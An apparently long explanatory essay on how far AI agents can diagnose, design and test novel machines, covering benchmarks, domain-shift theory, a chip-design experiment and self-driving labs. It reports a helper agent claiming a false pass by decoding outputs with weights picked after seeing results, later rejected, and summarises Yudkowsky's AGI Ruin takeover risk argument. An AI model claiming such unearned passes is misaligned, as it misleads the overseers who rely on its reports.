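A team that had never listed the concept as a possible cause would probably have ordered a third weld.

McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, tested this process on a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. The agent reads all the sensors and names a fault. If the answer is wrong, the agent chooses an action and another sensor reading before trying again. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 61% right on the first attempt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the most efficient, needing 1.74 attempts on average. Random guessing without repeats would take an average of five.

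One small open model, Nemotron 30B, needed 6.78 attempts, which is worse than guessing by elimination. The Nemotron models ran out of turns much less often when the harness listed which faults the agent had tried and which remained, so part of their problem was keeping track of faults rather than reasoning about mechanics. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

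### Diagnosis from existing data

Most diagnostic benchmarks involve large software services, where a fault in one component often produces symptoms in another. Progress has been fast. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model originally solved about 11% of the 335 failures in OpenRCA, an early benchmark of this kind. By August 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 45% of OpenRCA's queries in Codex, OpenAI's general coding harness, according to *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026).

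*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 90 fault-diagnosis cases from eight public collections. Running in Codex, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the faulty component first in 87.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 86.7%. On three cheaper models, general harnesses, which leave the investigation to the model, scored 65% to 77%, while published agents with built-in diagnostic procedures scored 16% to 53%. Statistical and causal methods without a language model scored 6% to 39%.

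Fixed procedures can fail, as they did when an online shop's inventory service became unreachable. The service reported no errors because requests had stopped arriving, but the shopping cart that depended on it reported many. One specialised agent followed a procedure that didn't include checking the logs, and identified the cart as the cause. Two statistical methods looked for measurements that had risen, but the important one had fallen. In Codex, the model wrote its own code to compare every component before and during the fault, and found the refused connections. This flexibility is valuable because a novel machine will break in ways that no procedure was written to handle.

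These cases are simpler than real incidents. Bi and colleagues excluded failures that left no visible evidence or had several separate faults, and they gave every method the list of components to choose from. An agent can also name the right component without understanding the fault. In about 30% of cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 investigations and found that correct answers often came with an incomplete account of how the fault had spread.

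### Repair by experiment

ACED's repair tasks more closely resemble work on an unprecedented machine. In each task, the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a bioreactor, has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments before it recommends a repair. The names and units are realistic, but the benchmark assigns the effect of each control at random, so the agent can't rely on prior knowledge of greenhouses. The repair must achieve at least 90% of the improvement that the best known repair would bring, and the agent must also explain the cause correctly.

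Astra passed both checks in 43% of cases, Sol in 32% and Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been among the best at answering causal questions, passed in less than 4%. Because the simulator can grade every experiment, the researchers could see where the investigations stopped. These are the percentages of cases in which each model reached each stage in its first run:

| Model | Tested a real cause on its own | Also in the helpful direction | Tried a working repair | Repaired and explained |
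|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 |

Opus often failed to isolate a real cause or moved it in the wrong direction, an easy mistake when a confounder has reversed the correlation. Astra and Sol were good at identifying causes and the direction to move them. They failed mostly because they got the dose wrong or missed a second control that the repair needed.

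Changing one factor at a time is standard practice in diagnosis, because a team that changes the weld and the alloy together can't tell which change helped. But the method misses causes that act mainly in combination, and 25 controls form 300 pairs, far too many to test in 15 experiments. Astra repaired 61% of the systems in which two controls acted mainly in combination. When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, no model repaired more than 6%. An agent that fixes one of these causes sees a partial improvement and has to recognise that something else is still wrong.

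A much simpler program did nearly as well as Astra at finding repairs. It measured the system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with output, and tested them in that order. It repaired 51% of the systems, compared with an average of 53% for Astra. Correlations can be a good guide to what to test first, even though they are poor grounds for a decision. But the program was much worse at explaining the cause, and it failed when there were two causes.

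Limited access to past results explains some of the failures. In the standard test, an agent sees only its latest result and its own notes, although it can also run code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history, its success rate rose from 41% to 56%. Sol did not improve with the full history. Its results varied between 22% and 43% across three runs under identical conditions, so small differences between models mean little here.

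Even when an agent tried a repair that worked, it explained the cause correctly only 55% of the time. Engineers can avoid being misled by such lucky repairs by writing down a prediction before they make the change. If a team believes that a fan rattles because the housing resonates at the motor's speed, it can predict that stiffening the housing will stop the rattle at that speed but make it return at a higher one. If the rattle stops at every speed, the stiffer housing may have worked for another reason, such as pressing a loose screw into place. The team might then design its next fan using a wrong causal model.

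## Generalising beyond known designs

A wrong causal model can go unnoticed for years if every new fan resembles the last one. The model becomes dangerous when the design changes, because past success no longer shows that it is right. Statistics offers almost no guarantee about a design far from everything on record. AI systems have nevertheless begun to solve problems that nobody had solved before, mainly where software can reliably check their solutions. In a direct test of precedent in engineering, an agent designing a textbook type of circuit still did much better when it had a detailed earlier design to work from.

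### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it meets later. Suppose a company stands solid steel rods on end and loads each one to 150 megapascals. The rods it has tested have been at most 20 times as long as they are wide, and all have held, since this steel doesn't yield below 250 megapascals. A program trained on these tests will predict that every rod holds.

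But a slender rod fails differently, by bowing sideways. If its ends are free to tilt, the stress at which an ideal rod buckles is

σ = π²E / (4L/d)²

Here E is the stiffness of the steel (about 200,000 megapascals), L is the rod's length and d is its width. A rod 50 times as long as it is wide buckles at about 49 megapascals. The program will be wrong about every such rod, even though all its answers so far have been correct.

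In this example the inputs changed but the rule linking them to the outcome stayed the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. In posterior drift, the rule changes. If the company puts its usual short rods in a furnace, their lengths are the same as before, but the steel softens and fails under a load it used to carry. A new machine can easily involve both kinds of shift, and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a limit on prediction error with a separate term for each.

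### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied how well a predictor trained on one set of cases can do on another. Their best-known result limits its error on the new cases:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + β

A model's error on new cases is at most the sum of its error on old cases, the distance between the old and new cases, and the lowest combined error that any one model of its type could achieve on both.

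- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of old and new cases that the predictor h gets wrong.
- ½d(S, T) measures distance by disagreement. Take any two rules the learner could have chosen, and compare how often they disagree on old cases with how often they disagree on new ones. The largest difference for any pair of rules is ½d, which lies between 0 and 1.
- β is the smallest total error, on old and new cases together, that any single rule can achieve.

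The program that predicts buckling made no errors on the old rods, and one rule (rods hold if they are shorter than about 29 widths) is right about all rods, so β is zero. If a tenth of next year's rods are 50 widths long and the others resemble the old ones, the distance term is 0.1. The bound on the error rate is then 10%, which is also the program's actual error rate. If all the new rods are 50 widths long, the distance term is 1 and the bound is 100%, which rules out nothing, and the program is wrong about every rod.

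In the furnace, the distance term is zero because the lengths haven't changed. But any rule based on length that is right for a cold rod is wrong for the same rod when hot, so β is 1 and the bound is again useless. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes the standard conclusion that when the best joint error is large, training on the old cases alone cannot be expected to produce a good predictor for the new ones.

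The distance is also related to how easily a program can tell old cases from new ones, and *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses this connection to train predictors. If the best such program, built from the same family of rules, has an error rate of e on an equal mixture of old and new cases, the distance term is 1 − 2e. Suppose a predictor gets 2% of past designs wrong and the best joint error is 1%. If the sorting program is wrong 45% of the time, the new designs are close to the old ones, and the bound is 2% + 10% + 1% = 13%. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, the bound is 93%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of tossing a coin.

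A first-of-its-kind machine is usually easy to tell from its predecessors, so the second figure applies. Using a more flexible model doesn't help, because a family of rules rich enough to describe complicated machines can also distinguish new ones from old ones. The project's director also couldn't calculate the bound, because estimating the distance requires a sample of new cases and estimating β requires their outcomes, and the director has only a single unbuilt design.

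The bound is an upper limit on error, and the actual error may be lower. A program that used the buckling formula would be right about long rods even if it had data only on short ones, but its accuracy would come from knowledge of the mechanism, which the test records don't contain. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) notes that accuracy on new cases can't be guaranteed without further assumptions.

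*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben David, Lu and colleagues, proves that some natural assumptions are also too weak, including the assumption that the rule stays the same. A popular remedy is to give more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. The paper shows that for some pairs of problems with identical-looking training data, this helps greatly with one and does serious harm on the other. The learner can't tell from the data which problem it has, so it needs a further assumption from elsewhere, which in engineering usually comes from a causal model of the machine.

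### Recombination and extrapolation

A designer can depart from precedent by recombination or by extrapolation. Recombination puts known parts together in a new way but uses each one under conditions where it has already been tested. Extrapolation uses a part or material beyond those conditions, as the company did with its long rods.

Combining proven elements in new ways is generally safer than using new elements. In the chemical plants that Merrow and colleagues studied, new steps caused far more trouble than new combinations of proven steps. Recombination also leaves plenty to discover. If a machine has five parts and each part has ten known versions, there are 100,000 possible machines, most of which nobody will have tried.

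A parts list doesn't always show whether a designer is recombining known parts or extrapolating beyond tested conditions. If a motor that has always run in open air goes into a sealed housing, every part is familiar, but the motor will run hotter than anyone has tested it. An AI system that only rearranges known parts can therefore still go beyond what it knows, and it has to notice when this happens.

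### A converter with and without a reference design

In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, agents solved more tasks with a library of reference circuits than without one, but that comparison doesn't show which design decisions a precedent helps with. For *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Kentaro Yoshioka gave three agents the same circuit to design, varied how much precedent each one had, and followed the work through to the physical layout.

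The circuit is a successive-approximation converter, which measures a voltage much as a balance measures a weight. It compares the voltage with half the full range, then adds or removes a quarter, an eighth and so on. A bank of capacitors serves as the weights, so accuracy depends on keeping the ratios between them exact. The converter had to produce an 11-bit number 5.12 million times a second, and its signal had to have at least a million times the power of the errors mixed in with it (60 decibels). The agents had to meet this target in a simulation of the finished layout, which includes the stray resistance and capacitance added by the wires.

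All three agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. One received a sanitised reference design, which Yoshioka had made from a converter his group built for an older project in a different manufacturing process. It included the architecture, the relative sizes of the components, design notes and pictures of the floor plan, but no confidential data about the original process. Another agent received only the specification. The third received the specification and was told to model every block in software, give each block its own requirements, and test the blocks separately before joining them. A supervising agent checked the results and could call in a helper that ran on a stronger model, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

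| | Reference design | Specification only | Specification and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal quality before layout (dB) | 66.0 | 61.2 | 66.8 |
| Signal quality after first layout (dB) | 57.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Final signal quality (dB) | 63.7 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Area (square micrometres) | 35,723 | 99,745 | 55,498 |
| Hours to first layout | 0.9 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Hours from start to sign-off | 18.9 | not reached | 26.8 |
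| Extra help | none | four pieces of human advice and a helper agent | a helper agent |

The hours are clock time and include pauses when an agent reached its usage limit.

Every agent met the 60-decibel target before layout, so all of them could design the circuit itself. Their results differed once they had to place the parts. The agent with the reference copied its floor plan, while the others had to invent one and left too much room around the wiring. The reference was useful mainly because it showed how the parts fit together, which Henderson and Clark call architectural knowledge.

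The prescribed method also seems to have helped. Before layout, the circuit from the agent that followed it had 5.6 decibels better signal quality than the circuit from the agent with only the specification, and used about half the power. This matters for unprecedented projects, which can have a working method but no reference design. The method did not make the layout any faster.

### Diagnosis and false passes

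The agent that had the reference design still lost 8 decibels in its first layout. Like the other two agents, it had a standard instruction to explain the loss by changing one thing at a time. It first removed the wires' resistance from the simulation, which improved nothing. It then removed the capacitance between certain wires and the plate that the capacitors share, which restored the performance.

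The agent found that it had scattered the smaller capacitors, so their longer wires picked up more stray capacitance, which upset the ratios between the weights. It wrote a program that reproduced the poor result of 57.7 decibels from the distorted weights, then moved the smaller capacitors into rings around the centre. The program predicted 63.9 decibels for the new layout, and the full simulation gave 63.6. Because the agent made this accurate prediction before the test, the result was much better evidence of understanding than a lucky repair would have been.

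The agent with only the specification struggled more. Its first fixes lowered the signal quality from 52.2 to 47.8 decibels. With help, it traced the problem to a tiny asymmetry in the comparator, the part that decides which of two voltages is higher, and raised the signal quality to 61.0 decibels. But in a simulation of an unusually slow chip, the converter could not finish its measurements in time. The helper shrank the capacitors to speed it up, which disturbed their ratios again, and the design ended 0.1 decibels short of the target.

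Agents also reported several false passes. One layout appeared to reach 67.0 decibels instead of the correct 57.7 because the software that calculates stray capacitance had treated capacitance between wires as capacitance to ground. A logic block with missing connections passed the standard comparison of layout and circuit, and one agent exported a layout file without the information about its ports. Shortly before the deadline, the helper claimed a pass by decoding the converter's output with weights it had chosen after seeing the results. The supervising agent rejected the claim because a real chip could not use such weights without calibration. Independent checks and the standard review questions caught all four problems.

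Commercial chip makers don't allow their confidential process data to leave the university, so Yoshioka separately tested two other models that ran on the university's own servers. Both attempted six tasks, each with a time limit. Kimi K3 passed five and MiniMax M3 passed two. Neither could repair a faulty voltage regulator from a description of its symptoms, which included failure to start and ringing at light load. The regulator had three defects, two in its connections and one in a component value. Yoshioka thinks the tasks would be easy for the strongest cloud models, but he could not test those models on the confidential process.

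Yoshioka ran each condition of the converter experiment only once, so luck could explain some of the differences in results. Nobody fabricated the chips, and the simulations left out electrical noise and mismatch, the small random differences between components that should be identical. Mismatch would disturb the ratios the converter depends on, so a real chip would probably perform worse.

More importantly, every agent had precedents to draw on. Textbooks describe successive-approximation converters, and Claude had very likely read about many of them during training. The agent given only the specification had no reference design, but it could still draw on general knowledge of how such converters work. The experiment therefore measures what a detailed precedent adds to that knowledge. An agent designing a new kind of machine would also lack some of the general knowledge and would presumably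 do worse, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse.

### Games with unknown rules

Researchers can test models on unfamiliar problems by inventing new ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win.

When the games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder reports an experiment from that time that shows extreme distribution shift. Using a harness hand-built for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

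GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% in a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

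Both of Astra's scores are informative. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol scored only 7.8% in it. The other harness better indicates what a working system could do, since a sensible project would not discard most of its director's reasoning after every step. But the difference between the scores also shows how much performance depends on memory. With memory preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

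Astra learned the rules efficiently. In the harness that preserves its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It kept track of objects and rules in a shorthand it made up. In a separate trial where it could run code, it built a causal model by experiment, on a small scale. It wrote programs for a maze with guards and moving patrols, added rules as it discovered them, and compared its predictions with what happened.

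ARC Prize does not claim that these results amount to artificial general intelligence. It says the games are tightly bounded in scope and format, have fixed goals and deterministic rules, and do not represent the complexity or open-endedness of the real world.

### Open problems in mathematics

Each of those games had an inventor who knew the answer. In mathematics, researchers can give a model problems that nobody has solved and still check the result reliably. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check step by step.

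Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra resolved two and the other models none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, and the five results cost over $220,000 in total. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The later total is weak evidence of success rates, because companies usually announce their successes without saying how many problems they attempted.

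One of Astra's results disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection has a different total. Erdős believed that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets where this fraction was as low as about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

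Astra could not have copied this answer, since nobody had found it, but that alone doesn't make it an extrapolation in the sense of the steel rods. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in a new way, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Recombination can still be very fruitful. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

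Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and decide whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For the benchmark, people had done this before the models began. A project's director has to find problems as well as solve them, but Adamczewski and Bloom stress that the benchmark measures only the ability to solve them, and that finding them is the harder part in much of mathematics.

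### What games and mathematics imply for engineering

These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read. Astra discovered the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer trials than most people need, and engineers do something similar with a first prototype. It also found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. Most inventions may well be new combinations of known ideas. If so, an AI system could contribute a great deal without extrapolating. Leading models are also improving fast, and their scores on the games rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months.

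The main reason for doubt is that games and proofs are unusually easy tests. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single observation can establish a rule. But a prototype may behave differently on a hot day or after a month of wear. Astra also did much worse on ACED's repair tasks, where experiments were scarce.

A reliable check also makes a low success rate tolerable. Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures in the main test, but nobody had to worry about the failures, because Lean accepts only valid proofs. A company with 68 designs for a new engine, two of which worked, would be much worse off if it couldn't tell which two. In Yoshioka's experiment, designs with serious faults passed the standard checks, although engineers have used and improved such checks for decades.

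The improvement from Sol to Astra gives some idea of how far progress in one area carries over to others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that scores rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, but only from 72.7% to 74.1% on the software benchmark DeepSWE. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranked Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A model that is better at games and proofs is therefore often better at practical work too, but sometimes only slightly.

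AI will probably help first in the parts of engineering that most resemble mathematics, where software can check the answer. Software can check whether two parts collide or whether a circuit is wired as intended, so an agent can try thousands of unfamiliar arrangements and discard the bad ones. It is much harder to check how a new material wears or whether an untried engine burns steadily. A simulation can check these only if its physics still holds for the new design, and a physical test may be too slow and expensive to repeat for each candidate.

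## How far thought and simulation can replace physical trials

A project director who needed fewer physical tests of an untried machine would have a great advantage. People have long disagreed about how many tests a sufficiently intelligent system could skip. Good reasoning can replace many of the trials used to choose among known options, but it is much worse at replacing trials that reveal something nobody anticipated. AI systems still rely mostly on people or specially built equipment to run the remaining trials.

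### The case for needing few observations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a strong version of the case that thought can replace physical trials in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where geniuses are common, stars begin to flicker and transmit a picture of about four million bits. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the third, people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

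Thinking of a theory is much easier than confirming it. Near the Earth's surface, relativistic effects change a falling apple's motion by about one part in a billion, and a webcam that distinguishes a thousand positions can't detect that. A superintelligence watching through the webcam would have to look elsewhere for evidence, as astronomers did with the orbit of Mercury.

In Yudkowsky's own story, a civilisation of geniuses also needs new data to find out which of its ideas are right, although it needs remarkably little. Years of work on the first picture leave two rival theories, and the first 128 bits of the second picture count heavily against one of them. The third picture forces a major change to the equations that fitted the second.

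Yudkowsky accepts a theoretical limit on how much can be learned from data. One bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity provides no information about it. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people achieve. He would bet that even a superintelligence won't come close to it, though he doesn't trust himself to set limits on such a mind.

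MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, repeats the argument and adds two real systems as examples. AlphaZero surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, and AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins after critics had doubted that even a superintelligence could. Both systems learned from a lot of data, however. AlphaZero played millions of games, which was easy because the rules of Go provide a perfect simulation. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over decades. The designers of a first-of-its-kind machine have neither a perfect simulation nor decades of experimental results to learn from.

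### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells, chemicals and hardware work at their own speed. Some data don't exist yet, as in particle physics, where researchers have to wait for a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. People impose constraints through laws, habits and clinical trials. The laws of physics rule some things out.

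Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, partly because he thinks intelligence can find ways around the limits, for example with better measuring instruments and parallel experiments.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that useful applications improve through feedback from real use, and that this feedback is slow where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars are one of their examples. A company can't put a million cars on the road to learn which situations they handle badly, because the first thousand already have to be safe.

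Yudkowsky could reply that this pace reflects how people and current machines learn, and that a better reasoner might learn from one near miss what a company now learns from a hundred. This is a fair point about the quantity of information, since a single photograph of a new pump contains millions of bits. But the photograph contains almost no information about how worn the pump's bearings will be after five years of use. To find out, someone has to run the pump for five years, or run it harder for a few months and rely on a causal model to predict the wear from normal use.

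Robot makers have many stories about problems they discovered only by trying. Understanding Robots, a newsletter, gives three examples. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every surface, but not on an extremely high-friction carpet. Fetch Robotics simulated a warehouse on the assumption that workers would go to the nearest robot. They didn't, and the difference greatly affected how well its software performed. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time. A better reasoner might well have anticipated the carpet problem, and perhaps the workers' behavior. The chip fault would have been harder to predict, because there was probably no sign of it when the robots were new.

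### How many tests it takes to choose a design

Even the best reasoning can't reduce the number of physical trials below a minimum, which depends on how many designs are possible and how many outcomes each trial can have. Suppose a company has a million possible designs for a battery, and exactly one meets its requirements. If each test is pass-or-fail, k tests have 2^k possible patterns of results. Nineteen tests have 524,288 patterns, too few to give every design its own, while 20 have 1,048,576. The company therefore needs at least 20 tests to be sure of identifying the right design. If each test is instead a measurement with 1,000 distinguishable values, two tests have a million patterns, so two could be enough in principle.

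These minimums are achievable only if every pass-or-fail test splits the remaining designs about evenly. If the company built the batteries one by one, each failure would eliminate only one design, and it would build about 500,000 batteries on average. It would do far better to test whether an electrolyte used in half the designs survives fast charging. But this works only with a causal model good enough to show that a result from one battery applies to all the others with that electrolyte.

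Simulation can shorten the list of designs before any testing begins. If it correctly discards 99.9% of a million designs, a thousand remain. A company that builds them one by one then needs about 500 batteries instead of 500,000. A company that chooses its tests perfectly gains much less, because its minimum falls only from 20 tests to ten. Simulation therefore saves the most trials when people would otherwise test almost at random.

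Unreliable tests raise the minimum. If a pass-or-fail test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it conveys at most

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.53 bits

instead of one, and the company needs at least about 38 tests for a dependable answer.

All of this assumes that the right answer is on the list. Suppose none of the million designs works, for a reason nobody has considered, and the 20 results are effectively random. Each design predicts its own pattern of results, so a million of the 1,048,576 possible patterns match some design, and there is a 95% chance that the tests will appear to identify a winner. Ten more tests would reduce that chance to about 0.1%. A director should therefore keep testing for a while after the answer seems clear. The extra tests can show that the list is incomplete, but someone still has to think of what is missing.

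### Projects with only one critical attempt

Even 20 tests are too many if the first failure ends the project. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that this is the main reason building AI far more intelligent than people is so dangerous. Engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but he thinks the first dangerously capable system will kill everyone if it has the wrong goals, leaving nobody to try again. He also expects some problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous, so success with weaker ones may be misleading.

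That argument concerns the control of AI, and most engineering failures are survivable, but part of it applies to projects such as a probe to the outer planets. The probe also has to work the first time, and its designers have to learn from trials that differ from the real flight. MIRI's essay applies similar reasoning to the AI itself. Nobody could let a system fail a million times at building nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of molecules, so a system that succeeded would have to extrapolate from problems where repeated failure was acceptable, and statistics doesn't guarantee that this extrapolation will work.

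The Manhattan Project shows that people can sometimes do without a full trial. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima was the first of its kind to explode. Los Alamos had tested the gun and measured the properties of uranium separately, the two interacted in a simple way, and there was too little enriched uranium to spare for a test. Implosion was much harder to calculate, so Groves paid for a full test of the plutonium bomb. Both bombs were very important to the project, but the scientists had a better understanding of how the uranium bomb's parts interacted.

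A director can often turn one critical attempt into several smaller ones. Before anyone tried to land on the Moon, Apollo crews orbited it, and one flew the lander to within about 16 kilometres of the surface. This helps only if the smaller attempts expose the same faults that the full attempt would.

### What fewer trials would do to the schedule

Even a perfect designer has to wait while other people build and test. If a share b of a programme's time goes into building and testing, and an AI system does everything else s times as fast, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

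1 / (rb + (1 − b)/s)

Here r is the share of the building and testing time that is still necessary. Suppose building and testing take up 60% of the programme's time (b = 0.6) and the AI system saves no trials, so r is 1. Instant design then makes the programme 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. A ten-year programme would still take six years.

| Building and testing time that remains | Other work ten times as fast | Other work instant |
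|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Half | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| A sixth | 7.1 | 10 |
| A tenth | 10 | 16.7 |

Once the other work goes ten times as fast, speeding it up further adds little unless the trials also take less time. By the same arithmetic, the tenfold speed-up Amodei forecasts would require cutting this programme's building and testing time by at least five sixths. He was writing about biology, where trials take up a different share of the time, but they would have to get shorter there as well.

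The formula assumes that design and testing never overlap. But a director can order parts before the design is finished or run several trials at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued several approaches in parallel. This saves time but costs more money. Fast design can also add to the testing work if a system produces a promising new concept every hour but is not good at deciding which ones deserve a test.

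### How a system chooses its next experiment

Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for deciding what to test next when each trial is expensive. Suppose a team wants to make a new glue as strong as possible by changing its curing temperature and time.

1. People choose the settings that may vary, the range of each, and the result to measure. This defines the search space.
2. The system runs a few trials spread across the space.
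3. It fits a statistical model to the results, usually a Gaussian process. For every untried setting, the model gives a predicted strength μ and an uncertainty σ. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so the uncertainty grows with distance from the settings already tested.
4. The system scores the untried settings and picks the one with the highest score.
5. It runs that trial, adds the result to the data and goes back to step 3, until the money runs out or no setting promises a worthwhile gain.

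A common score is the expected improvement over the best result so far, f:

EI = (μ − f) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

Suppose the best glue so far holds 30 megapascals. The model predicts 32 for one setting, with an uncertainty of 1, and 29 for another, with an uncertainty of 8. The expected improvement is 2.0 for the first setting and 2.7 for the second. The system therefore tries the second, despite its lower predicted strength, because it has a better chance of producing a much stronger glue.

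This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but the method depends heavily on which variables the team lists at the start. It won't test roughening the surface before gluing if nobody listed surface treatment. The model can also miss a sudden change, such as a temperature above which the glue decomposes, if no trial has come near it. A language model can help with the first problem by suggesting variables the team forgot.

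### Results from automated laboratories

An automated laboratory, or self-driving lab, connects such a method to equipment that carries out the chosen experiments. Adesiji and colleagues reviewed how many trials this saves in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025). Their acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the lab needs. The median was 6, which means the lab would need 10 experiments where the reference strategy needed 60. The factor tended to be higher with more variables.

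A sixfold reduction in experiments is large, but it is often measured against random sampling. A skilled chemist wouldn't choose recipes at random, so the reduction compared with a good human team is probably smaller. The figure also covers only experiments within a search space fixed beforehand.

CRESt, a system that MIT researchers described in 2025, combines language models, Bayesian optimisation and robotic equipment. The researchers chose the goal and the available ingredients, and the system used published knowledge to narrow the search before it began optimising. In three months it explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in search of a fuel-cell catalyst. The best one contained eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. This result doesn't show how many trials a human team would have needed to find the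 same catalyst.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported another large search in February 2026. GPT-5 designed experiments for a remote-controlled laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of producing a protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best. People had again chosen the process and the target.

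The system succeeded because its trials were easy enough to run by the thousand, whereas Yudkowsky's hypothetical superintelligence needs only three frames of video. Running many trials is very useful for developing the materials and components of a new machine, which a laboratory can often test in small samples, but it doesn't help with the complete machine if each prototype takes a year to build.

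Researchers have begun to automate trials of physical tasks too. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties*, a press report from June 2026, describes ENPIRE, a harness from robotics researchers at Nvidia. It lets coding agents run trials on several robots in parallel, check the results, reset the equipment and rewrite the software that controls the robots. Automatic resetting matters because, as *Understanding Robots* explains, a person usually has to put everything back after each attempt, and 160 trials took the start-up Pantograph a day and a half with six robots.

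### What AI systems can do with robots

An AI directing a project without human workers would need robots to assemble and test its prototypes. Until recently, general-purpose language models were very poor at controlling robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published in July, gave several models control of simulated and real robots. Understanding Robots reports that, on a standard set of tasks for a robot arm, the best general model succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 86% for a model specialised in robotics.

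In September, GPT-6 Astra proved much better at controlling robots than earlier models. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, tests how well models control real robot arms. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that the success rate for putting a block into a bowl rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra completed 57.1% of attempts in RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated handling tasks, while the best specialised model of the usual type completed 28.0%.

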